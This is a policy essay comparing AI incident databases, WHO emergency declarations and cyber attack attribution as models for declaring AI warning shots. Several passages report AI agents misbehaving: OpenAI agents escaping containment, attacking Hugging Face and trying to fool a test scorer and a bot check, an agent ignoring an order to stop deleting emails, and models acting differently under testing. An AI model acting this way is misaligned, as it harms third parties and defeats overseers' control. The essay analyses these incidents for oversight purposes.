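The AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit maintains, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. Anyone can submit a published report, and an editor decides whether to include it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions. Was there a specific event? Can they identify an AI system? Would the harm probably have happened without it? Was there real harm, or a credible near miss? Does at least one source support the essentials? According to the guide, the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim".

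These rules exclude some events that would matter for a warning shot. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, the database's editors count it as a near miss, but they usually don't if the robot's own safeguard stops it. They also tend to leave out failures confined to testing. The notes that OpenAI's agents left one another in May would therefore probably have counted, at most, as an "issue", the database's category for hazards that haven't yet led to an incident.

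The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. It draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Two OpenAI models sort AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, then classify the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. An incident is therefore relabelled a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. Another OpenAI model writes the title, summary and severity rating from three articles. The OECD doesn't verify the articles, and it asks readers not to report the monitor's contents as the OECD's official view.

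The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also takes submissions from the public. It covers sudden public events that cause or could cause harm, according to the definition Sidhu and colleagues quote. Its records can be sparse. *Why We Need to Know More* compared its fields with those of the AI Incident Database and found that AIAAIC gave only a year where the AI Incident Database gave start and end dates.

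The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to rate ten kinds of harm in each, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Database | Source of reports | Who classifies them | Severity label | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions and editors' own research | Human editors | None on many entries | About 1,600 (November 2026) |
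| OECD monitor | News articles | OpenAI's models | Written by a model | About 19,533, including hazards (2 December 2026) |
| AIAAIC repository | Public submissions and published reports | AIAAIC | Impact data for premium members | More than 1,000 (an old figure) |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | AI Incident Database | A language model | 1 to 5 for each of ten harms | 1,600 (18 November 2026) |

The MIT count comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and the AIAAIC figure from a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. The OECD's total is about 12 times MIT's, partly because its monitor counts warnings as well as events. On 1 December, the OECD's *AIM* added a former OpenAI researcher's prediction that AI could make asset prices collapse, and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. It also included a test in which OpenAI's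 GPT-6 models broke into a simulated network, labelled it an incident, and put it in the same entry as a real attack on the Canadian government.

### One attack, at least 14 entries

The AI Incident Database has one entry for the Hugging Face attack. According to an editor's note in an early copy, AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604*, the entry was created on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's admission. By 24 November, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* had 12 reports attached, including statements from both companies. Its one named editor, Daniel Atherton, noted that he had inferred the date of the attack, 11 July, from Hugging Face's account. He had also added later findings, including that the agents created nearly a million shortened links for the attack and tried to use another AI model to get past a test that screens out bots. He noted that some of their attempts might not have succeeded.

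This is careful work, but the 12 reports don't include the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, the best outside evidence on what the agents were trying to do. The description still says that the models "accessed test solutions" and leaves out their main aim, to fool the scorer. Someone who read only the description would get OpenAI's explanation from July.

The OECD's monitor has at least 13 entries on the attack and its aftermath, dated between 20 July and 6 September. Multiple entries are likely because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles may become separate events. The first, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), appeared before anyone knew whose agent it was. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), from 25 July, gives the right dates and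 classes the attack as an incident with economic and reputational harm.

Other entries are less accurate:

- OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) puts the attack on 22 July, nine days after it ended.
- OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) merges it with incidents at Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot.
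- OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) blames a trial of a new mode for OpenAI's coding agent. A day earlier, OpenAI had published its technical report, which traced the attack to its cybersecurity tests.

The monitor also has separate entries for OpenAI's pause in development (OECD, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face*, 2026) and for an investigation by the state of Alabama (OECD, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, 2026). Under the AI Incident Database's rules, both would be responses to an existing incident.

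The two databases also handle corrections differently. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise an entry when later reporting undermines it, and to consider removing it if the evidence no longer supports AI's involvement. The OECD's monitor writes its summary when it adds an event, so a correction published a week later may become another entry while the mistaken one stays up. MIT takes corrections through a feedback form but depends on the AI Incident Database to fix the underlying reports.

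### How much classifiers agree

Editors at the AI Incident Database use words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" to signal doubt, but these words don't show how much doubt there is. The title of Incident 1604 still uses "reportedly" for the compromise of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, although OpenAI admitted it in July and the editors' guide advises stating admitted events directly. Readers therefore can't tell from the word alone whether an event has been admitted or is an unconfirmed rumour.

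Labels are more precise when they include the annotator's confidence. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification system for the technical causes of AI failures in which annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". An annotator could mark OpenAI's role in the attack as known and a flaw in the model's training as potential. But the AI Incident Database hosts several classification systems, and nobody has applied any of them to every incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported that only 214 incidents had labels from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

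CSET's annotators often couldn't determine whether harm had occurred. In an older set of labels on the AI Incident Database, they marked 41 incidents as harm, 15 as near misses, and 44 as unclear.

The best measurement of agreement between reviewers comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same ten incidents, using the same reports and instructions. Their agreement was 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU AI Act and only 0.31 on the severity of harm, using a kappa statistic on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

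The reviewers weren't allowed to use outside information, so they all had the same evidence, but they still disagreed. The reports were incomplete, and the categories required judgement. In the Hugging Face attack, one person might rate the damage by what the agents took and another by what it cost to rebuild the systems, without either being mistaken.

With their original instructions, several AI models matched or beat the human level of agreement on severity, but that level was low. On EU risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. The researchers then rewrote the instructions until one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on all five classification systems. They used the same ten incidents throughout, so the result may not hold for others, and they plan to check it on a larger sample.

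A severity label from one of these databases is therefore a poor basis for declaring a warning shot. It also rates the harm that has occurred, which is different from judging whether the incident was a warning. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker includes a national security assessment that comes closer, because it rates threats by novelty, imminence and autonomy. But these ratings still depend on public reports, which seldom cover what a stronger model would have done.

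### Money, independence and attention

Unlike METR and AISI, the databases don't need AI companies' goodwill, because they don't ask for access. But their finances are less secure. In a post about its funding, the AI Incident Database proposed a one-year trial of partnerships with companies that help others manage risk and comply with rules. In return for support, partners would get early access to data and direct input into the database's development. Such companies have a mild interest in making AI incidents look common, since worried customers buy more compliance services. There is no sign that this has affected any entries, but a database that had to declare warning shots would need steadier funding.

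The OECD developed its monitor with support from a private foundation. The monitor uses OpenAI's models to classify news about OpenAI, which is awkward, though the models did label the Hugging Face attack an incident. Ordinary errors are probably a bigger problem than bias, because one model's mistakes can affect thousands of entries.

All the databases can miss what journalists and companies don't make public. One of Anthropic's break-ins happened in January 2026, but it couldn't appear in any of them until the company disclosed it in September. Atherton and McGregor warn that English-language stories and prominent companies are likely to be overrepresented, and that a lack of records doesn't show that there were no incidents.

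Counts also depend on where editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July. At least 15 concerned Kosovo, because he had noticed fake videos around an election there and worked back through the local press. His search preserved cases that few people outside Kosovo had heard of, but Kosovo's share of the added incidents isn't a reliable measure of its share worldwide.

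Rising totals have the same problem. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* reported more than 1,200 incidents in the database in 2025, and the database held about 1,600 by November 2026. More harm could explain the increase, but so could more AI use, more reporting or more work by editors. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A surge in stories about new products would lower that share even if AI were becoming more dangerous.

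### Patterns across small events

Databases are most useful for finding connections between events that look minor on their own. Atherton's roundup lists 19 new cases of errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records, including false quotations or citations linked to ChatGPT, Claude and the legal research tool CoCounsel. One invented quotation suggests a careless lawyer, but when products from several companies make the same kind of error, the problem is probably in how language models work.

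Some of the cases involving AI agents look more like warnings. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of an AI alignment director at Meta, even though she had told it to stop. In September, OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside sites in 53 instances. One page of the AI Incident Database collects incidents involving developers of AI agents, including the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's break-ins. Together, these cases suggest that agents from several developers ignore limits when they pursue a task.

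Such cases are easy to pick out afterwards, but the AI Incident Database's counts gave little advance notice. The database added 11 incidents involving agents or cybersecurity between May and July, after listing seven in one category and five in another, with some overlap, in the previous three months. Several developments from late July missed the cutoff, but even a complete count might have shown nothing unusual before OpenAI's admission.

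In the invented case of forty purchasing agents, no newspaper would report an unauthorised payment of less than $200. But the AI Incident Database also accepts "variants" without outside coverage. These are further incidents with the same system, causes and harms as a known one. Once one firm's case was public, the other 39 firms could submit theirs as variants. If they named the model, an editor could see that it was the same one each time.

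Such a pattern could itself be a warning shot if the cases shared a cause and that cause could lead to much worse harm. An editor couldn't establish either condition from the reports alone, since the developer would hold most of the necessary records, including the total number of agents. The editor could still publish the forty cases together and ask for an investigation, which requires far less certainty than declaring a warning shot.

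## How are international disease emergencies declared?

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". This means an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. No one has a similar power to turn a dangerous pattern in AI incidents into an official warning.

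The power to declare an international disease emergency comes from the International Health Regulations, which legally bind 196 countries. Governments adopted the current version in 2005, two years after the SARS outbreak. The previous version, from 1969, covered only a few named diseases and was little use against a new one, as Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) explains.

### What a country has to report

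Countries must notify WHO of even a single case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS, and human influenza caused by a new subtype. Officials don't have to decide whether the case is dangerous. One person with a new kind of flu may recover within a week, but the virus could still cause a pandemic, so governments agreed in advance to report the first case.

For other events, officials use the four questions in Annex 2 of the Regulations:

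- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) breaks the questions into 11 smaller ones, with examples. The impact can count as serious even if officials have found few or no human cases. Requests for information from foreign officials or the international media are enough to answer yes to the last question, so a government that wants to keep an outbreak quiet may have to report it partly because journalists abroad are asking about it.

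Officials who don't know enough to answer the questions should still keep WHO informed and consult it. California's law on AI incidents, by contrast, may let a company stay silent until it knows more.

An AI version of the four questions would probably have flagged the Hugging Face attack as soon as OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The attack had reached another company's systems and OpenAI called it unprecedented, so two of the answers would have been yes, whatever the agents' motive was.

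### When a government doesn't report

WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as those from journalists, doctors or charities. It must first assess a report and ask the government concerned to verify it. The government must reply within 24 hours and provide whatever public health information it has. WHO then offers to help assess the risk. If the government refuses this help, WHO should share what it knows with other countries when the danger is great enough.

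WHO used this procedure at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its staff in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. WHO asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. WHO can't fine a government for replying late or send investigators into a country without permission.

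A country may hide an outbreak, but other governments must tell WHO, within 24 hours if practicable, when they find infected travellers or contaminated goods that have crossed a border. WHO may therefore learn of the outbreak after a foreign hospital tests just one of the country's citizens.

### Who advises and who decides

The Director-General chooses an Emergency Committee for each event from a roster of experts. At least one member should be an expert nominated by an affected country. That country can present its case but can't delay the meeting. According to WHO (2023), the organisation checks members for conflicts of interest at each meeting. The committee gives its views, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

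The Regulations give the committee a smaller role than people often assume. A Director-General who thinks an emergency is under way must first consult the affected country. If the two agree, the committee only has to advise on how countries should respond. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency. Until 2026, however, every Director-General convened the committee before declaring an emergency.

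A declaration lets the Director-General issue recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed. Countries don't have to follow them.

| Emergency | Committee's advice | Declared |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | In favour | 25 April 2009 |
| Ebola in West Africa | Unanimously in favour | 8 August 2014 |
| COVID-19 | Divided on 22 and 23 January, in favour a week later | 30 January 2020 |
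| Mpox | Against in June; nine against and six in favour in July | 23 July 2022 |
| Ebola in Congo and Uganda | In favour, two days after the declaration | 17 May 2026 |

### H1N1 and the secret committee

The H1N1 flu of 2009 was the first emergency under the new rules. WHO also had a separate scale of pandemic phases, which it raised from phase 3 to phase 5 within four days of the first committee meeting, according to the dates in Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee examines undue influence, coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010). On 11 June Margaret Chan, then Director-General, announced a pandemic, the highest phase, which activated vaccine contracts that governments had already signed. But the phases measured how widely a virus had spread, not how ill it made people, and H1N1 turned out milder than many had feared.

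A year later, *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), published in the medical journal BMJ, reported on WHO's handling of experts with ties to drug companies. The BMJ editorial *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* gave the example of an expert who wrote WHO's guidance on antiviral drugs while receiving payments from Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu. The editorial also objected that only people inside WHO knew who the committee's 16 members were.

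WHO replied that it had withheld the names to protect the experts from commercial and other influences, and that it had based its decisions on clearly defined criteria (Intellectual Property Watch, *WHO's Chan responds to allegations of misconduct on flu pandemic*, 2010). Lobbyists do find it harder to pressure people they can't identify, but secrecy also prevented the public from checking whether drug companies were already paying the experts.

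WHO published the names of those on its H1N1 emergency committee in August 2010, when the pandemic was over. *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* (Sukkar, 2010) reported that five of the 16 had current or past ties to the pharmaceutical industry. The sums listed in WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* are modest. One member had consulted for five drug companies, for less than $10,000 each time, and an adviser had earned under $7,000 from such work in 2007. Another member advised the airlines' trade association, which had reason to fear travel restrictions, so not all the interests favoured a declaration. WHO had told the committee about these interests and judged that none justified excluding anyone.

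WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011) describes an expert review that took testimony in sessions open to governments and the media. The review found shortcomings but no evidence of malfeasance, according to Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response*. WHO could probably have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing the names and interests of the emergency committee's members at the start. The Regulations now require the Director-General to tell countries who sat on that committee and what it advised.

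An AI panel would face the same problem, because most qualified people have ties to AI companies or to campaigns about AI risk. Publishing the members' interests before the panel gives its advice would at least let others judge the advice with those interests in mind.

### Two late declarations

In 2014, WHO was warned about Ebola months before Chan declared an emergency. Guinea reported the outbreak in March, and by the end of that month Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating patients there, had called the epidemic unprecedented. A WHO spokesman publicly disagreed. In June the charity said the outbreak was out of control, but Chan didn't convene the committee until 6 August. By the time she declared the emergency two days later, countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

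Internal emails that the Associated Press later obtained showed that WHO officials had worried in June that declaring an emergency could anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. The power to use outside reports therefore helped little, because the officials had reasons not to use it. An AI declarer that depended on companies for access, as AISI and METR do, might hesitate in the same way.

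The delay over COVID-19 was much shorter. When the committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members were split, and several thought it too early to declare an emergency because the only choices were yes and no. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had succeeded Chan, held off. A week later the committee agreed to a declaration and he made one. By then, confirmed cases in China had risen from under 600 to more than 7,700.

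It isn't clear how much difference the week made. Even after the declaration, many governments did little until Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, although the word had no legal force under the Regulations at the time.

### The new "pandemic emergency"

The 2024 amendments gave it legal force by adding a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". An infectious disease reaches this level only if it meets four conditions:

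- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action, involving the whole of government and society.

A Director-General could therefore declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals were full. The conditions also cover more than how far a disease has spread. The main weakness of the phases used in 2009 was that they relied on spread alone. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 and apply to 182 of the 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. The United States is among those that rejected them. WHO doesn't appear to have declared a pandemic emergency so far.

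The new level doesn't solve the problem the committee had in January 2020, when its members wanted something milder than an emergency for a threat they weren't yet sure about. Negotiators discussed an "early action alert" of this kind but left it out of the final text.

### Declaring against the committee's advice

Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, began spreading in many countries at once in 2022. In June the committee advised against declaring an emergency, though a few members disagreed. A month later reported cases had risen from about 3,000 to more than 16,000, in 75 countries and territories, but only five people had died. This time nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Tedros declared an emergency anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's backing.

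All 15 members had the same evidence and the same written criteria. Some opponents noted that most patients were recovering and that the virus was still spreading mainly among men who had sex with men, whom a declaration might stigmatise. Supporters cited the rapid growth in new countries and the chance to stop the virus before it became established. Part of the disagreement was probably about the harm a false alarm would do rather than about the virus.

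If the committee had held the power to decide, WHO would not have declared an emergency in July. Tedros could act because the decision was his, and everyone knew he was responsible if it was wrong. WHO published the committee's reasoning alongside his own, so outsiders could see how contested the decision was. In a disputed AI incident, governments would learn more from a published 9–6 split than from a vague statement that all 15 experts could sign.

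### Declaring before the committee met

On 5 May 2026, WHO heard of an unidentified illness that was killing people in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence*. On 15 May, Congo's national laboratory found Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment, in 8 of 13 samples. The same day, Uganda confirmed a case in a traveller who had died in its capital, Kampala.

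Tedros consulted both countries' health ministers and declared an emergency on 17 May. WHO (2026) confirmed that he was the first Director-General to do so before convening a committee. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The declaration came 12 days after the first alert, compared with about four and a half months in 2014.

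WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) is a good example of how to declare an emergency without knowing everything. It gives evidence for each part of the legal definition. WHO acknowledges "significant uncertainties" about how many people were infected, then explains why the outbreak was probably much larger than the eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases counted in Ituri. It also states that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency.

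The first version of the statement included a confirmed case in Congo's capital, Kinshasa. When a second test came back negative, WHO corrected the text the same day and printed the old and new wording at the bottom. The error didn't affect the argument for the declaration, which rested on the pattern of deaths and the cases in Uganda.

The speed didn't stop the epidemic. By 24 November Congo had reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). Fighting in the region has kept health workers from reaching patients, and the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone noticed. Cases also appeared in Kenya and Nigeria, though WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) recorded no new ones there as of mid-November. In August the epidemic still didn't qualify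 as a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), and in November Tedros kept the ordinary emergency in force.

Some governments also ignored WHO's advice not to close borders or restrict travel and trade, which WHO gave because such measures push people towards unmonitored crossings. Within days the United States barred travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days, according to Völkerrechtsblog. Uganda had reported its two cases promptly and had found no spread among their contacts by 22 May, but its citizens still faced the restrictions. A government that saw this might wait longer before reporting its own first case.

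An AI company might likewise delay a report if it had seen a more open competitor lose customers.

### What an AI declarer could copy

An AI version of the always-notify list would be fairly easy to write. It could include an agent copying its own weights outside the company, or breaking into a stranger's systems during a test. A company would report every such case without first deciding whether catastrophe had become more likely. Some of these events would turn out to be trivial, but reporting them privately would do far less harm than a public false alarm.

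Criteria for the declaration itself would be harder to write. "Extraordinary" has no precise meaning. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein, 2025) studied 101 committee statements and called for a standard interpretation of WHO's criteria and clearer communication. Vague criteria still help, because a declarer has to explain how an event meets them and critics can dispute each step. Whoever declares AI warning shots could publish worked examples in advance, as Annex 2 does for notifications.

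WHO also publishes risk ratings alongside its declarations, which partly solves the problem that a declaration can only be yes or no. On 22 May it rated the Ebola risk as very high for Congo, high for Uganda and the surrounding region, and low for everyone else. An AI declarer could also give separate ratings, perhaps one for companies running the same model and another for the public.

More than one body can have the power to declare an emergency. Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, can declare a continental emergency, and it did so for mpox in August 2024, a day before WHO made its own declaration. In May 2026 Africa CDC was again consulting experts about a declaration of its own, according to IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026). If WHO's head had been reluctant to upset a government, as officials were in 2014, Africa CDC could have declared an emergency first.

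### Where the comparison fails

Most of WHO's procedure relies on several parties being able to examine the cause of an outbreak. In May, laboratories in Congo and Uganda found the same virus in different patients, and a second test ruled out the case in Kinshasa. An infected American then went to Germany for treatment, where doctors could also test for the virus. Even if Congo had denied the outbreak, Uganda could still have tested a dying man in Kampala.

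Independent laboratories still need a test that can detect the virus. GeneXpert, a machine many laboratories use to detect Ebola, can't detect Bundibugyo virus, and WHO wanted urgent checks on another system used in the field. But scientists can run two tests on the same sample to find out which is wrong. Testing also doesn't change how a virus behaves, whereas some AI models may behave differently if they detect that they are being tested.

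An unreleased AI model can stay on one company's computers, but if its agents attack someone else, they leave traces on the victim's systems. Hugging Face's records of those traces served much the same purpose as Uganda's samples. The records could prove that an attack had happened, but they couldn't show why the agents had attacked or whether they would do it again. Only the model and its transcripts could help answer those questions, and OpenAI held both. Outside investigators read transcripts but never got to test the main model.

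## How are major cyber attacks attributed and graded?

Evidence about a cyber attack is also scattered, because the victim holds the damaged machines and only the attackers know what they intended. No organization can officially declare a major cyber attack the way WHO can declare a global health emergency. Instead, victims disclose attacks, security firms publish technical evidence, governments say who was responsible, and insurers or monitors estimate the damage.

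The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), which began on 31 August 2025, followed this pattern. JLR issued updates about its halted factories, including its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), which announced an extension of the shutdown to 1 October. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was supporting the company but named no attacker (NCSC, 2025). Others linked the attack to a loose hacking collective, and in October a nonprofit estimated the cost at £1.9 billion. In July 2026 Hugging Face, like JLR, disclosed the attack against it, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

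### When separate records agree

In December 2020 the security firm FireEye found that someone had broken into its network and stolen its hacking tools. It traced the break-in to Orion, a network-management program that the American company SolarWinds sold to governments and large firms. The attackers had hidden a back door in an update that up to 18,000 customers installed. FireEye published the technical traces of the attack so that other organisations could search their own records for them.

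| Date | Who | Evidence of their own | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 December 2020 | FireEye | Its own breached network | A state was probably behind the attack, which came through SolarWinds |
| 14 December 2020 | Volexity, a security firm | Records of earlier break-ins at a think tank | The same group had carried out those break-ins |
| 17 December 2020 | Microsoft | Its own systems and its customers' | A state had attacked dozens of its customers |
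| 5 January 2021 | Four US agencies | Government investigations and intelligence | The attackers were "likely Russian in origin" |
| 15 April 2021 | US government | The same, after three more months | Russia's foreign intelligence service did it (high confidence) |
| 15 April 2021 | UK government | British intelligence, and possibly American | It was "highly likely" that the same service did it |

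The companies' findings weren't fully independent, because they all began with FireEye's discovery. But Microsoft found the back door on its own machines, which a mistake in FireEye's logs couldn't explain. Britain's agreement is probably weaker evidence than Microsoft's finding, because British and American agencies share intelligence closely and may have relied on the same secret sources.

The finding was also harder to suppress because several parties had the evidence. On 18 December the secretary of state blamed Russia, and the next day President Trump suggested that China might be responsible. By then several companies had published what they knew, and less than three weeks later Trump's own agencies pointed to Russia.

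An AI company could help others check its account by publishing the same sort of traces, which Anthropic left out of its report on the 2025 espionage campaign.

### Secret evidence and planted clues

In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and leaked employees' emails and unreleased films. The studio was about to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government, citing similarities to earlier North Korean malware and overlapping internet addresses. It said it couldn't publish all its evidence because it had to protect its sources.

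Many security researchers doubted that North Korea had hacked Sony. Hackers can reuse other people's code and route their traffic through hijacked machines, and one security firm thought a former Sony employee had been involved. In January 2015 the FBI's director added that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real IP addresses. The New York Times then reported that American spies had broken into North Korean networks before the attack. That would explain why the government was so sure, but it gave outsiders no evidence they could check. The Justice Department published a detailed case only in September 2018, when it charged a North Korean programmer and described the email and social media accounts that tied him to the attack.

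The FBI was very probably right, but the sceptics had good reason to doubt it in 2014 because the evidence they had seen was weak. If a government wants people to agree quickly about an AI incident, it can't take four years to give its reasons.

Attackers can also plant misleading evidence. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malware disrupted the Wi-Fi and took down the official website. Some analysts found clues pointing to North Korea, and others found code that resembled the work of Chinese groups. The best clue was a hidden record of the tools used to build the malware, which matched a record in a North Korean group's malware. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, then noticed that those tools couldn't have produced the rest of the program. Somebody had copied the record to frame North Korea. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military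 intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

Kaspersky caught the forgery by comparing the record, which is easy to fake, with the program itself, which is harder to fake. An AI agent's written reasoning is also easy to fake, and even if it isn't faked, it may be wrong about why the agent acted. Investigators can compare the reasoning with the agent's actions, or restart the model with different information, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

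### Saying how sure you are

American intelligence agencies try to distinguish how likely a conclusion is from how confident they are in the evidence for it. An analyst might think that Russia probably carried out an attack but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one informant. British analysts use "highly likely" to mean 80 to 90% and "almost certain" to mean at least 95%. Britain said it was "highly likely" that the Russian service was responsible for SolarWinds, which left a 10 to 20% chance that it wasn't.

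These conventions would suit the early days of an AI incident. A company could say that a badly configured test was probably the main cause, but that its confidence was low because nobody had yet run experiments on the model. Readers would then know the company's best guess and what might change it. Anthropic's July diagnosis of its break-ins gave no probability.

### Why there is no independent attribution body

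Governments are often reluctant to show their evidence, and people suspect them of accusing rivals more readily than allies. Several groups have therefore proposed an independent body to attribute attacks. In 2014 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggested an international council to attribute attacks and judge disputes about them. In 2017 Microsoft called for an organisation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to investigate attacks by states and publish the evidence.

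The most detailed plan is in *Stateless Attribution* (2017), a report Microsoft commissioned from the research institute RAND. RAND proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of technical and policy experts from companies, universities and other organisations, with no government members. The consortium would investigate major attacks and publish its findings, methods and degree of confidence so that other experts could challenge them.

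None of these proposals took hold, probably because the people with the best evidence had little reason to share it. A government that attributes an attack itself can choose when to speak and whether to retaliate. If it gave its evidence to an outside panel, it might expose its spies. Security firms sell much of what they learn, and victims worry about lawsuits. A panel without governments might not have persuaded the accused either, since Russia could dismiss a group of mostly Western companies as easily as it dismisses the US government. The CyberPeace Institute, which opened in Geneva in 2019 with money from Microsoft and other donors, came closest to the idea, but it has mostly helped victims and documented attacks.

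An independent AI investigator would face fewer of these obstacles. A government could require OpenAI to hand over its transcripts without exposing a spy, because the company holds them rather than an intelligence agency. The developer is also often known, since its name is on the model or it has admitted the incident. But if a state stole a model and used it for an attack, investigators would have to identify the attacker as well as explain what the model did.

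### Grading the damage

Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a nonprofit, estimates the cost of cyber attacks, as it did for the JLR attack, but doesn't try to determine who was responsible. CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale* reports that the insurer CFC and the law firm Weightmans launched the centre, which considers attacks that could cost more than £100 million, affect several organisations and leave enough data to assess. The CMC grades these attacks from 1 to 5, as meteorologists grade hurricanes, although Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Sets Its Sights on US Expansion* also lists a category 0. The grade depends on the financial cost and the number of British organisations affected, according to Wired-Gov's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched*.

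Insurers wanted the scale because they can price ordinary losses but not a single attack that hits thousands of customers at once. *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (Leiserson, 2025) describes how an insurer could exclude category 5 attacks from a policy instead of trying to define such attacks in legal language.

The centre has published two gradings of attacks from 2025:

| Attack | Grade | Estimated cost | How far it spread |
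|---|---|---|---|
| Retailers Marks & Spencer (M&S) and Co-op, April | Category 2 | £270 million to £440 million | Two retailers, their suppliers and partners |
| Jaguar Land Rover, August | Category 3 | £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion | More than 5,000 organisations |

For the retail attacks, the centre could compare the companies' statements with outside data. Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a ‘Category 2 cyber hurricane’, say UK experts* reports that M&S estimated its losses at about £300 million. Transaction data from another company indicated that daily spending at M&S fell by 22% during the attack and that online sales dropped almost to zero. The centre lowered its estimate after M&S restarted some online sales sooner than expected.

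It also had to decide whether the two attacks were one event. It combined them because they happened close together, used similar methods and probably had the same attacker, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*. It left out an attack on the department store Harrods, for which the same hackers had claimed responsibility, because it had too little information about that attack. An AI grader would need a similar rule for when to combine incidents, in cases like the forty firms' purchasing agents.

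A team of four to six people, led by two actuaries, worked full time for over a month on the JLR attack. Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* reports that JLR was unable to comment, so the team used public data and spoke to JLR's suppliers. Five experts then tested the findings in a half-day workshop. The group included Sadie Creese, a professor of cyber security, and the group's chair, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre.

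The centre said its estimate could change because it didn't know whether the attack had reached the systems that control JLR's factories, or when production would fully recover, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. Leiserson thought the centre's first two reports were impressive but noted that it would have to validate them as more data came in. The centre has a short record, and although it aims to grade an attack within 30 days, it took about two months to grade the retail attacks.

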